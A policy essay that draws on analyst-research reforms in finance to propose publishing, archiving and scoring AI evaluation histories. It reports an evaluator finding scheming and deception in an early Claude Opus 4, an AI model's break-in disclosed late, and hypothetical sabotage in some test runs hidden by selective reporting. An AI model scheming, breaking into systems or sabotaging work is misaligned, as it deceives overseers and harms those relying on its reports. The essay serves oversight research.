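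AI developers control access to their models, whoever pays for the evaluation. At a summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that Britain's AI Safety Institute had received such access from only one major developer, Google DeepMind. The institute had public funding and government backing, but no law required companies to give it access. Access has improved since then, but evaluators can still get too little time. OpenAI gave METR about three weeks with an early version of o3 before releasing the model in April 2025.

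Developers can also control what evaluators publish. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI shared confidential information about how it had trained the model, and in return required that its communications and legal staff approve METR's report. Anthropic held a similar veto over METR's review of its August 2026 risk report but did not use it. In both cases the evaluator learned more by accepting the condition, and readers had to trust that the developer had not softened the result. The British institute has published under a different restriction. Its May 2024 report on tests of five models identified them only by colours, so nobody could use the results to choose between products or check a developer's claims.

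Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic against releasing it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in its system card, said it had since largely fixed the underlying problem, and released a later version. This is partly how testing should work, because the evaluator found a problem and the developer changed the model. But Apollo's verdict was on the early version, and readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account of the version released to customers.

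The developer also decides which evaluators to invite next time. Suppose three honest, donor-funded evaluators would put the chance of a failure at 2%, 5% and 8%. If the developer gives access only to the most optimistic, the public sees 2%, even though nobody has distorted their estimate. Companies may have chosen underwriters in the same way, by picking those with the most optimistic analysts.

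### FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics benchmark shows how much a funder can obtain besides the result. Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of very hard, unpublished problems. Keeping them unpublished mattered because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being able to solve the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

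OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems in FrontierMath, and could see nearly all of the solutions. Its contract barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch also held back the solutions to 50 of them so that it could check for itself.

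When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. That does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the public model differed from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But outsiders could not tell whether it had, because OpenAI, which had the most to gain from a high score, had seen the answers. Under a rule like the one that made banks disclose banking fees in each research report, readers would have known about the funding from the start, and the people who wrote the problems could have considered it when deciding whether to take part.

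### Standards, licences and a right of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes standards for outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded an institute to promote such audits. The paper defines four levels of assurance, which rise with the auditors' access to private information and the time they have. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they should be able to rule out serious deception by the company. Labels like these would help readers tell a three-week test from a long inspection, since both can be described as "independently evaluated".

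As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but if developers may choose among the licensed bodies and pay them, each body has a reason to be a little easier to satisfy than its competitors. Regulators avoided this problem in the Global Settlement by having consultants pick the research firms.

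The EU's code of practice does more to give evaluators access. Companies that sign its safety chapter must normally bring in independent evaluators before release and give some of them free access afterwards. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators for publishing their findings, provided they follow rules on responsible disclosure. The company still selects the evaluators, and there are exceptions, such as when it can show that a new model is as safe as an older one.

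Independent funding would not be enough while developers control access to their models. An independent stock researcher could study any listed company from its public accounts without a bank's permission. An AI evaluator can do the same only with models already on sale. It needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off, which is why METR had to accept publication conditions even though it is funded by donations. To secure independent evaluation, a law would have to give evaluators the right to test models before release, a minimum period for testing, and the right to publish without the developer's approval, except for details that would help attackers or expose trade secrets. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose the evaluators.

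Independent evaluation would still need funding. A levy on developers could provide it, as the settlement did for independent research, but with no fixed end date. Every few years, regulators or other users of the evaluations would decide which evaluators had earned more funding. The levy would also have to support good salaries. Some of the star analysts who left Wall Street research went to investment funds that could pay them more, and the people best able to test an AI model can usually earn more by helping to build one.

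## Publishing analysts' past forecasts

Separation, fines and independent funding are meant to reduce the pressure on forecasters. Publishing old forecasts leaves that pressure in place but lets others see how the forecasts turned out. This is easy to do because a bank or an AI developer already holds most of the material, but there is less evidence that it works than there is for the other measures.

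### How publication could improve forecasts

Regulators hoped that readers would stop following analysts whose buy ratings kept failing, and that the analysts' banks would lose those readers' trades. Announcing the settlement, Donaldson (2003) said in *Prepared for Delivery at SEC Press Conference Regarding Global Settlement* that quarterly disclosure would give the public the tools to judge how useful an analyst's research was.

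Individual investors could not easily check analysts' track records themselves. In *New York State Attorney General Eliot Spitzer's Keynote Address*, Spitzer, who pursued the banks, complained that data on past recommendations cost far more than a private investor could pay. The sellers also barred buyers from using the data to give individual investors objective measures of performance. The company Investars could study analysts' results only because it had collected their recommendations one by one from public sources. Knowledge at Wharton's *The Merrill Lynch Settlement* reports that some observers thought the market could help correct biased research if regulators gave investors the right data.

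Employers could also use the records. The sanctioned banks already had to score their own analysts when they set pay, but published forecasts would let a research director compare them with competitors' analysts covering the same stocks. An accurate analyst at a small firm could use the record to demonstrate that accuracy to a larger one. Employers had room to improve how they judged analysts, since the star analysts of the period ranked in the top tenth for forecast accuracy no more often than chance would predict.

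Analysts might also take more care because their errors would be visible. This could work even if hardly anyone looked, as long as analysts believed somebody might.

Each explanation predicts something different. If readers penalise bad records, prices should react more to forecasts from analysts with good records. If employers penalise them, inaccurate analysts should lose their jobs more often once their forecasts are public. If analysts take more care, errors should fall soon after publication begins, even among analysts whose jobs are safe.

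### Target prices before and after 2002

The closest thing to a test is *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on the Information Content of Target Prices*, which examines 216,613 twelve-month targets. Analysts set 47,442 of them between 1 November 2000 and 8 September 2002. They set the rest between 9 September 2002, when most of the SRO rules' disclosure requirements took effect, and the end of 2006.

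According to GAO, a firm had to print the price chart of past ratings and targets only after it had been rating the stock or setting targets for it for at least a year. The chart never had to go back more than three years. Firms also had to explain how they calculated a target and what might prevent the stock from reaching it.

The study first works out the return that each target implies:

implied return = (target price − share price the day before) ÷ share price the day before

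It then estimates how much the share price moved over the three days around the target's release for each extra percentage point of implied return. The estimate allows for the company's size and finances, the analyst's experience, recent market conditions and other news. An extra 10 percentage points of implied return moved the price by 0.176% before the rules and by 0.569% afterwards, about three times as much.

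The study also compares each target with the share price a year later. The first four rows below come from its averages, expressed as percentages of the share price when the analyst set the target. The last row is the average implied return minus the average bias, and is approximate because a few targets lack a later price.

| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Return implied by the targets | 24.2 | 15.0 |
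| Bias | +30.9 | −2.6 |
| Absolute error | 42.6 | 29.7 |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 43.0 | 40.4 |
| Return the stocks actually earned | −6.7 | +17.6 |

Before the rules took effect, the average price target for a stock trading at $100 was about $31 too high. Afterwards, it was slightly too low. The study concludes that the rules virtually eliminated the bias.

However, most of the fall in bias came from higher stock returns. Analysts lowered the return implied by their targets by about 9 points on average, while the stocks' actual return over the following year rose by about 24 points. If analysts had kept implying a return of 24.2%, their average bias would still have fallen from 30.9 points to about 6.6. The study adjusts for the market's performance in the six months before each target, but not in the year the target was meant to predict.

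The gain in accuracy has the same weakness. About four fifths of the fall in mean squared error came from lower bias. The scatter of the errors hardly changed, so analysts became only slightly better at telling which stocks would do well. Markets were also calmer after 2002, which makes forecasting easier. When the study adjusts for volatility and other conditions, the average absolute error falls by 6.3 points instead of 12.9.

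The stronger price reaction is better evidence, because the study measures it over three days and adjusts for market movements. The main rival explanation is the switch to three-level rating scales. Ratings became less informative, so investors might have relied more on target prices to judge how much an analyst liked a stock. If so, only targets published with a recommendation should have gained influence. To test this, the study splits the targets into three groups.

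| Target published with | Share of all targets | Price move per 10 points of implied return, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation | 15.3% | 0.416% | 1.019% |
| An earnings forecast only | 54.1% | 0.012% | 0.330% |
| Neither | 30.5% | 0.043% | 0.197% |

All three groups gained influence. The first two figures in the lower rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so targets published without a recommendation had no detectable effect on prices before the rules.

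A second check uses the date each broker changed its scale. Targets gained influence after the rules took effect even at brokers that had not yet switched, and switching brought no further gain. Brokers switched quickly, so these samples are small. Together, the two checks make it unlikely that the new scales caused the change.

The stronger price reactions to targets also lasted. Reactions from 2007 to 2017, excluding the financial crisis, were not significantly different from those of 2002 to 2006. Targets also moved prices more during the crisis than they had after the technology crash, so a falling market alone cannot explain the weak reactions before the rules. The study compares these periods only on price reactions, not on bias or error. Stronger reactions show that investors trusted targets more, but the publicity around the reforms may have been the reason.

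### What the chart itself contributed

The chart requirement took effect with the rules that separated analysts from bankers, and every brokerage had to follow both. The study compares one period with another and has no comparison group of analysts exempt from the rules, so it cannot isolate the chart's effect.

One of its findings points to separation as the cause. Before the rules, analysts set more optimistic targets for companies that were raising more money from outside investors and lenders, which made those companies attractive to bankers. This link weakened after the rules. A chart should restrain optimism about any company, whether or not it needs a bank, so weaker pressure from bankers explains the result better than the charts do.

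The study also suggests that analysts worked harder on their targets because the chart would show their errors, but it doesn't test this. A researcher could test it with the rule that required a chart only after a firm had covered a stock for a year. If the chart made analysts more careful, their targets should improve around the first anniversary of coverage. The test might understate the effect, because analysts who know a chart is coming may be careful from the start.

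Even with a complete record, readers would need years to identify a biased analyst. After the reforms, the errors still had a standard deviation of about 40 points. If an analyst sets targets for 16 stocks in a year and the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 40 ÷ √16, or 10 points. An analyst who is 10 points too optimistic therefore looks much like an unbiased one who has had a bad year. Halving that uncertainty takes 64 targets, or four years of forecasts. In practice, the errors are not independent, because a market crash makes all 16 targets look too high at once, so the record is even less informative about bias. Comparing analysts who covered the same stocks at the same time removes much of this shared error.

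### The files that nobody studied

The files that sanctioned banks published under section II.2 until 2010 would have allowed that comparison. Their publication is the most direct precedent for publishing AI evaluation histories, but no published study appears to have examined whether it made forecasts less biased or more accurate.

Researchers had little need for the files because commercial databases already held most analysts' forecasts. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes* used price targets from one of these databases. Studies comparing the sanctioned banks with other firms also measured the combined effect of all the settlement's terms. Corwin and colleagues found that favouritism towards clients at these banks had disappeared by 2009, after four years of published forecasts. Publication may have helped, but so may the fines, the separation of research from investment banking, or the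 new analysts.

The timing would still allow a better test. The separation terms were in force by the end of 2004, the first files were due in June 2005, and the court ended the publication requirement in March 2010. After that, the banks still had to keep analysts physically apart from bankers and review the analysts' accuracy internally. A researcher could use a commercial database to compare the twelve banks' target prices with those of other firms around the start and end of publication. If the sanctioned banks' targets became more optimistic than their competitors' after March 2010, publication had probably restrained them. A researcher should interpret that result with some caution, because the court removed several other terms the same day and the financial crisis had just reshaped the industry.

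The files also left out the independent research that the settlement made banks buy. Institutional Investor's *Settling for Nothing* objected that customers could not assess how reliable this research was, because only the banks' own forecasts had to be public. The reports bought under the settlement got worse in the later years, and a published record might have revealed this sooner. In AI, the same omission would let an outside evaluator criticise a developer's predictions without anyone checking the evaluator's own.

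### Other rules on publishing past forecasts

Regulators elsewhere, and those who oversee credit-rating agencies, have chosen different designs. The two American rules for analysts are included for comparison.

| Rule | What it makes public | Comparison with the outcome | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price chart, from 2002 | Ratings and targets for one company | Share price on the same chart | No view of an analyst's whole record |
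| Section II.2, 2005 to 2010 | All ratings and targets, some earnings forecasts | None | Readers must do the scoring |
| European Union, from 2016 | Recommendations from the past twelve months | None | Old recommendations drop off the list |
| South Korea, from 2017 | Past targets and their gap from the actual price | Percentage gap | One company per report |
| India, rules from 2025 | Performance figures checked by a verification agency | Done by the agency | Analysts can choose not to advertise a record |
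| US credit-rating histories | Each rating and every later change | Defaults | Publication can lag by a year or more |

The European list gives each recommendation's date, author, direction and target price, along with the share price at the time. But the list covers only twelve months, and a target usually has a twelve-month horizon, so it drops off the list at about the time a reader could first check it. A rule on AI predictions would have to keep each entry public well beyond its deadline.

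Under Korea's rule, an analyst who set a target of 130 for a stock that reached only 100 has to show the gap in a later report on the same company, so readers don't have to calculate it.

India assigns the calculation to a separate body, the securities regulator's Past Risk and Return Verification Agency, which checks the performance figures that analysts and investment advisers want to advertise. Verification stops them from inventing results, but those with poor results can choose not to advertise them. Readers would then see accurate figures from an unrepresentative group. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could submit only its successful predictions for verification.

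American credit-rating agencies offer the most useful format. Like AI developers' outside assessors, many of them work for the companies whose products they judge. The SEC makes them publish the history of each rating in a standard machine-readable form, with the date of every change and a code for events such as default. They must keep a history public for years after they withdraw the rating, so readers can still see how they rated a bond that later failed. The SEC lets agencies wait twelve months, and in some cases longer, before publishing a rating change. That delay matters more for an AI model that its developer replaces within months than for a ten-year bond.

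The place of publication differs too. People see the European, Korean and American analyst charts or lists when they are already reading a recommendation, but they have to look for a separate file. In 2005, staff at NASD and NYSE worried that research reports contained so many disclosures that readers might miss the warning about conflicts. They proposed moving the details of conflicts to firms' websites but keeping the price chart in the report, where investors could readily find it.

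### Korean analysts' lost advantage

These rules show what regulators can make firms publish, but neither they nor the largest recent study of Korean analysts settles whether forecasts improve as a result. For that study, Kim Jun-seok of the Korea Capital Market Institute examined about 700,000 reports from 2000 to 2024, according to Financial News' *They only tell you to buy, so why read them?* (2026). Stocks rated "Buy" beat the market by an average of 0.59% a month, or about 7% a year, from 2000 to 2012, and by 0.03% a month from 2013 to 2024, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For "Strong Buy" ratings, the figure fell from 0.94% to 0.15%.

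Kim also tested a strategy of buying the stocks with the best ratings and target prices and betting against those with the worst. The strategy's monthly return fell from 1.14% to 0.07%.

Kim attributes the change largely to a 2013 scandal over leaked inside information at the entertainment company CJ E&M and to the tighter regulation that followed. Analysts lost their informal access to companies' secrets, and their recommendations lost most of their value.

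The study divides its data at 2013, four years before the rule on publishing gaps, so it cannot measure that rule's effect. It does show that analysts remained optimistic after the rule. The vast majority of reports still carry some form of "Buy", which Kim attributes to analysts' wish to stay on good terms with companies. Negative signals have remained more useful. After 2013, the stocks with both the lowest ratings and the lowest implied returns still trailed the market.

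The Korean figures also show that a good past record can mislead. An investor who studied the record at the end of 2012 would have seen thirteen years of valuable recommendations, just before the value disappeared. If Kim's explanation is right, the record reflected access as well as skill. An AI evaluator's record could mislead in the same way if a developer stops giving the evaluator access, or if new models fail in ways that the old ones did not. The record therefore needs to show what access the evaluator had for each evaluation.

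### What an AI history would list

The terms the SEC agreed with the banks are a workable starting point for publishing AI evaluation histories. They tied each forecast to a named analyst and a stated period, and each rating to a definition. A table of AI evaluations needs columns for the equivalent information, and several more.

| Column | In the banks' files | In an AI evaluation history |
|---|---|---|
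| Subject | Company | Model and version, including models used only inside the developer |
| Author | Analysts who certified the report | Person who signed the assessment, and any outside evaluator |
| Date | Date of the report | Dates of the test, the conclusion and each later change |
| Rating | Rating and its definition | Risk rating and the definition in force that day |
| Forecast | Target price and earnings | Probability of a defined event, or a range for a measured quantity |
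| Deadline | Period for the target or earnings | Date by which the event must have happened |
| Basis | None | Tests run, state of the safeguards, evaluator's access and funding |
| Outcome | None | What happened, when it became known and who decided |

Anthropic's February 2026 judgment that the risk from its models was "very low" included no specific forecast or deadline, so nobody could record an outcome for it. If the company had also given a 5% chance that by 31 August it would disclose a break-in by one of its models, the recorded outcome would now be "yes, 30 July". That one result would not prove that 5% was a poor estimate, but readers could consider it alongside the company's other predictions.

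The outcome column needs two dates because incidents can come to light late, as Anthropic's January break-in did. If a prediction is about break-ins rather than their disclosure, somebody will sometimes have to reopen an entry that looked settled.

Section II.2 covered only the forecasts that a bank chose to make. Most AI risk reports contain few scorable predictions, so a rule for AI developers with the same wording would produce a nearly empty table. A law would have to set some common questions for every developer, such as whether a model will gain unauthorised access to an outside system within six months. Outside evaluators should answer the same questions about the same models. Otherwise a reader could not tell whether a forecaster was careless or the model was hard to predict, just as a stock analyst's errors are hard to judge without the errors of other analysts who covered the same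 companies.

The banks' delays of almost six months would be too long for AI developers, which may release a newer model in that time. A developer could add each prediction to the public file on the day it publishes the assessment. It could also include its earlier predictions and their outcomes in the next system card, as analysts include the price chart in their reports. Predictions about confidential models could go to a regulator first and become public later, with their original dates.

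Such a table would at least let outsiders see who predicted what, when, and what happened, which they mostly cannot do today. The finance evidence also gives some reason to hope for less reassuring forecasts, since analysts lowered their targets after 2002, but separation and a falling market could have caused the same change. It gives little reason to promise greater accuracy, because the spread of analysts' errors barely changed. A developer that makes a few dozen predictions a year will also take longer to build an informative record than an analyst with hundreds of targets.

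Legislators could avoid repeating the mistake of 2005 by building a test into the rule. The regulator would choose half the questions at random and tell each developer, before it answered, that only its predictions on those questions would be published. The developer would still send the regulator all its predictions. If the public predictions were less biased or more accurate than the private ones, publication would be the likely reason.

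## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

A record of past forecasts is useful only if it contains what analysts published at the time, including the forecasts that failed. Much of the research on analysts relies on a commercial database called I/B/E/S (the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System). *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of its recommendations, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. From one copy to the next, between 1.6% and 21.7% of the entries had changed.

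### Seven copies of one database

Every copy started in October 1993, so any two should have matched for the years both covered. Ljungqvist and colleagues matched entries by broker, company and date and found four kinds of change. Some ratings had changed, for instance from "buy" to "hold". Some entries had disappeared, and new entries had appeared with old dates. Other recommendations had lost the analyst's name, which removed them from that analyst's track record.

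| Copies compared | Ratings altered | Entries deleted | Entries added | Names removed | Total, as a share of the earlier copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 and 2001 | 2,241 | 13,049 | 8,647 | 179 | 10.8% |
| 2001 and 2002 | 493 | 13,302 | 8,661 | 17 | 8.4% |
| 2002 and 2003 | 8,973 | 4,318 | 18,471 | 5,000 | 13.1% |
| 2003 and 2004 | 2,411 | 3,965 | 33,335 | 18,059 | 17.4% |
| 2004 and 2005 | 1,589 | 92,244 | 3,208 | 541 | 21.7% |
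| 2005 and 2007 | 121 | 4,535 | 1,892 | 32 | 1.6% |

I/B/E/S scores ratings from 1 for "strong buy" to 5 for "strong sell". The entries that changed between the 2002 and 2003 copies averaged 1.98 before and 2.28 after, which made analysts' past advice look more cautious. Between the 2004 and 2005 copies, the average moved the other way, from 2.89 to 1.78. Random errors would have left these averages roughly unchanged. Bold recommendations, those at least one level away from the average of other analysts, made up a disproportionate share of the changes in every copy.

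The changes made some track records look better than they were. A standard test of lasting skill ranks analysts by how stocks moved around their upgrades and downgrades in one half-year, then compares the best and worst fifths in the next. In the corrected data, the best fifth beat the worst by roughly 2.6 percentage points over five days. That gap was 20.5% larger in the 2002 copy and 15% larger in the 2001 copy. Anyone who used those copies to choose analysts would have overestimated how well past success predicted future success.

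Other changes made analysts look worse. In the 2004 copy, stocks rose by an average of 2.30% in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the corrected data. When Ljungqvist and colleagues retested three well-known findings, the effects generally kept their direction, but their size depended on when a researcher had downloaded the file.

### Fraud or clerical error

The first drafts of *Rewriting History* raised the suspicion that someone had cleaned up Wall Street's record while regulators were investigating it. According to an early abstract, buy recommendations that later lost the analyst's name had earned up to 11% a year less than the others, and analysts whose records improved as a result went on to have better careers than their abilities warranted. Ritholtz (2007), in *Analyst Back Dating Scandal*, quotes a later draft that compared the 2002 and 2004 data and found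 that a strategy of buying the top-rated stocks and betting against the lowest-rated looked 15.9 to 42.4% better on the newer data. At one prominent broker, 91.5% of the 234 added entries were sells, which multiplied its number of sell ratings by 20.

Thomson blamed technical glitches and said the scholars had used the wrong data tapes. The scholars withdrew the paper and later reissued it with more results, as *More on I/B/E/S Revisions* (2007) recounts. In a comment under Ritholtz's post, a Thomson spokesman called the scholars' claims "baseless and without merit". But on 22 May 2007 Thomson began giving selected clients confidential guidance in which it acknowledged that tens of thousands of entries had changed by mistake.

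Thomson traced most of the additions and deletions to the table its clerks used to convert each broker's wording into the five-point scale. If a broker changed "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk might overwrite the old wording instead of adding the new one. The next time Thomson generated the history, its software could not translate "market perform" and left out every old rating with that wording. In September 2001 one broker lost all 1,716 of its "market perform" ratings. Thomson restored them in November 2002, apparently without telling subscribers, and did not find the cause until 2007.

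An accident of this kind removes or restores a whole category of ratings at once, so its effects are not random. The other causes were also systematic. Thomson had wrongly included computer-generated ratings from eight groups, and later removed them. Sells were as common as buys among those ratings. Analysts' names disappeared when Thomson reorganised the table of which analyst covered which company. Most of the altered ratings came from brokers that had adopted a new rating scale and asked Thomson to convert their old ratings to match.

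The published paper treats the changes as inadvertent, and its longer comparison weakens the case against the banks. In all but one copy of the data, the sanctioned banks' entries needed correcting less often than other firms' entries did. Still, the explanation comes from Thomson, which had a reputation to protect. A reorganised table also does not obviously explain why the recommendations that lost their analysts' names had performed so badly.

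In December 2006, Thomson changed the process that had removed names, and it fixed the translation problem the following spring. The September 2007 copy reversed the errors that the scholars had identified, but it kept the ratings that had been restated at brokers' request. Ljungqvist and colleagues had to undo those restatements themselves to recover what investors had originally read. Thomson then planned an "as-was" version for researchers. It also let brokers withdraw their old recommendations from the database, though it notified clients when they did.

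Thomson's archive failed even though Thomson was independent of the banks whose forecasts it stored. Outsiders learned of the problem because three scholars had old copies of the archive to compare with new ones.

### Forecasts that analysts never published

Even a perfectly preserved record can mislead if analysts stop publishing when they turn pessimistic. McNichols and O'Brien studied this problem in *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (1997), using data on 523 analysts at 129 brokerages. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997) reports that analysts tended to start covering a company when their information was favourable and to drop it when it was unfavourable. Their last report on a company therefore rarely included the bad news. The companies they dropped were less profitable, and those that no analyst in the sample covered were less profitable still.

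Suppose an analyst rates ten stocks "buy" and six of them beat the market. If the analyst drops three of the four losers before the results are in, the remaining record has six successes out of seven. The success rate then appears to be 86% instead of 60%, even though every remaining entry is genuine and unedited.

Researchers cannot easily reconstruct the missing coverage afterwards. *Identification of analyst coverage initiations* (Jung, Yu and Zhao, 2023) checks the start dates that researchers usually infer from I/B/E/S against reports in which analysts announced that they were starting to cover a company. Every usual method produced many false start dates and missed many real ones. A reliable record therefore needs explicit entries for when coverage began, when it ended and why it ended.

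An AI developer that leaves a test out of its next system card is like an analyst who drops coverage of a stock. The test may have become too easy to be useful, or the result may have been embarrassing. Readers cannot tell which unless the developer records the reason.

### The best of many private tests

AI developers can also run many tests and publish the one they like best. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. These votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased models there without publishing their scores. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

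Choosing the best score can produce a gain from luck alone. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants whose scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one variant has about a 7% chance of scoring at least 15 points above the average. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The expected value of the best score is:

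expected best score = average score + c × standard deviation

Here c is the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws, c is 1.54, so the best of the ten variants is expected to score about 15 points above the average. For 27 draws, c is 2.00, so the expected gain is 20 points.

Variants of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so choosing among them gains less than this calculation implies. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how large a lead must be before chance and selection are unlikely to explain it. In their scenarios, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders cannot work out the right figure for a real developer because they don't know how many variants it tested or how similar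 the scores were.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was due to chance. That is correct, but a developer that can submit several variants and publish only one can benefit from chance by choosing the variant with the highest score.

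The two sides disagree about how much this matters. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena objected that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would fade to nothing as new votes arrived. The formula above gives a standard deviation of about 27 points for the simulation and about 5 for Arena's estimate. Part of the gap arises because the simulated variants also differed in quality. A developer that picks a truly better variant has a better model to release, and new votes will not erase that advantage.

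Arena's argument is fairly strong for a leaderboard that collects votes every day, but it does not help with a safety test that a developer runs before release and never repeats. A developer that tried ten versions of a hacking test and published only the lowest score could make its model look about 15 points less capable than its average score would show. For a dangerous ability, the highest score may be the more useful one, because an attacker can also try many times.

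After the dispute, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 began labeling scores "provisional" if more than ten models had been in private testing at once. The label stayed until 2,000 new votes had arrived. By April 2026 Arena was marking the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it had enough new votes. The labels warn readers that a score may be partly luck, but they do not reveal how many variants a developer tried. Arena still sends private results only to the developer, which can withdraw a variant during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently.

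Developers can also test one version and release another. Arena acknowledged that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard. An evaluation history therefore has to identify the exact version behind each result.

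### Reports and scores that change later

Developers have good reasons to revise what they publish, but readers need access to the earlier text. Anthropic has published two versions of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier promise. Someone who has only the current policy cannot check whether Anthropic kept a promise it made under an older one.

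A change of method can also alter old results. The *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Arena changed its "steerability" score for AI agents on 30 September 2026. The old score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena said it would also publish past scores recalculated with the new method. This makes old and new models easier to compare, just as brokers' restated ratings made their histories consistent. But readers relied on the old scores before the change, so a good archive would keep both sets.

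### How to build the archive

Four measures would address most of these problems. The first applies before a test begins, and the others govern what happens to its results.

The developer would register each test in advance by filing the model version, the test, the planned number of runs, the scoring method and the result that would change its risk rating. Each plan would get a number and stay visible until the developer published a result or explained why there was none. Developers also need to run exploratory tests without a plan, and they could publish those results labeled as unplanned. A standing list of risks to test would make missing entries easy to see, as a list of the companies an analyst covers does.

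An AI evaluation history should include every run. In February 2026 OpenAI tried the ten research problems of First Proof, a mathematics challenge for AI systems, and published all ten attempts. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that at least five had a high chance of being correct, and that the company had changed its mind about another it had first thought correct. In the challenge's second batch, human referees graded several AI systems' answers to ten more problems, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences published charts of the grades by system and problem. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* describes a design in which every system had to be publicly available and use the same surrounding software, with its costs recorded. Readers could therefore compare the systems' failures as well as their successes.

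Readers needed the number of attempts to interpret OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026. The company published 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model produced a result worth publishing on about 9% of them. If OpenAI had tried only 400 problems, the same 372 results would imply a rate of 93%. The 9% also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, so a list of all the problems would be more informative than the total.

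Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten problems at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. If it had tried 100 problems to get those ten solutions, the cost per solution, including the failed attempts, could have been as high as $20,000.

Each run of a safety test is only a sample of how a model behaves, so readers need the results of every run to estimate how often the model misbehaves. If a model sabotages its work in 10% of runs, a developer that runs the test 20 times would expect about 18 clean runs, and could truthfully publish any one of them without mentioning the rest.

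**Developers can deposit time-stamped copies with outsiders.** A developer can prove that a confidential document existed by a certain date by publishing its hash that day. A hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from the file, and changing even one character of the document produces a different code. When the developer later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. But a hash cannot show that the record is complete. A developer could write two opposite predictions, publish a hash for each and later reveal only the correct one. To prevent this, the archive that receives the hashes would number every submission and require the developer to release all the documents by a set date. An outside body would also need to hold the full documents, since a hash is useless once the file is lost.

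Thomson's translation error affected the I/B/E/S database for years, which shows that relying on a single outside body is not enough. Several archives should hold copies and compare them regularly, so that they notice within weeks if one of them overwrites a record by mistake.

**Publishers should log corrections without erasing the original.** The day after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, it withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) links to a public history file in which the company announced the withdrawal and gave the reason. Without that file, someone who saw the remaining 719 manuscripts might have concluded that the original release contained no known errors.

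In an AI evaluation history, each correction should give the old and new values, the date, the reason and the person responsible. It should also list any later conclusions based on the old value. Such a log would have linked Anthropic's late discovery of the January break-in to its February risk rating of "very low", while keeping that rating in the record.

A developer could still evade all four measures by testing in secret first and registering only the tests it expected to pass. To discourage this, a regulator could check a random sample of the developer's internal computer logs for tests missing from the archive. The developer would face a penalty for hiding a test, whatever its result.

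Archiving is easier to apply to AI than rules on bonuses or reporting lines, because the material is already digital and developers can deposit it without reorganising their staff. No study of analysts shows that a better archive would make forecasts more accurate, but nobody can measure accuracy reliably without a better archive. The Californian and European rules on keeping safety documents leave the files with the developer. Lawmakers could also require developers to deposit copies with outside archives on the day of publication.

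## Scoring predictions about AI systems

Someone has to decide whether each archived prediction came true. This is quick for a stock analyst's target price, because the exchange publishes the share price on the day the target falls due and the analyst's employer cannot change it. Some predictions about AI have equally clear outcomes, but for others, people can look at the same events and disagree about whether the prediction came true. The predictions that matter most, about catastrophes, may never have an outcome to score.

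### Which predictions have an outcome

| Prediction about | Possible outcome | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | The published score on a set date | Which version of the test counts |
| A release date | The release | Whether a release to a few customers counts |
| The length of task a model can do | An estimate from timed tasks | Few long tasks to test with |
| Usefulness at work | Several rival measurements | People disagree about which one matters |
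| Effects on jobs | Employment statistics | Nobody can observe the same economy without AI |
| A catastrophe | Perhaps none | A quiet year fits almost any low probability |
| Harm that a safeguard prevented | None | Nobody sees what would have happened without it |

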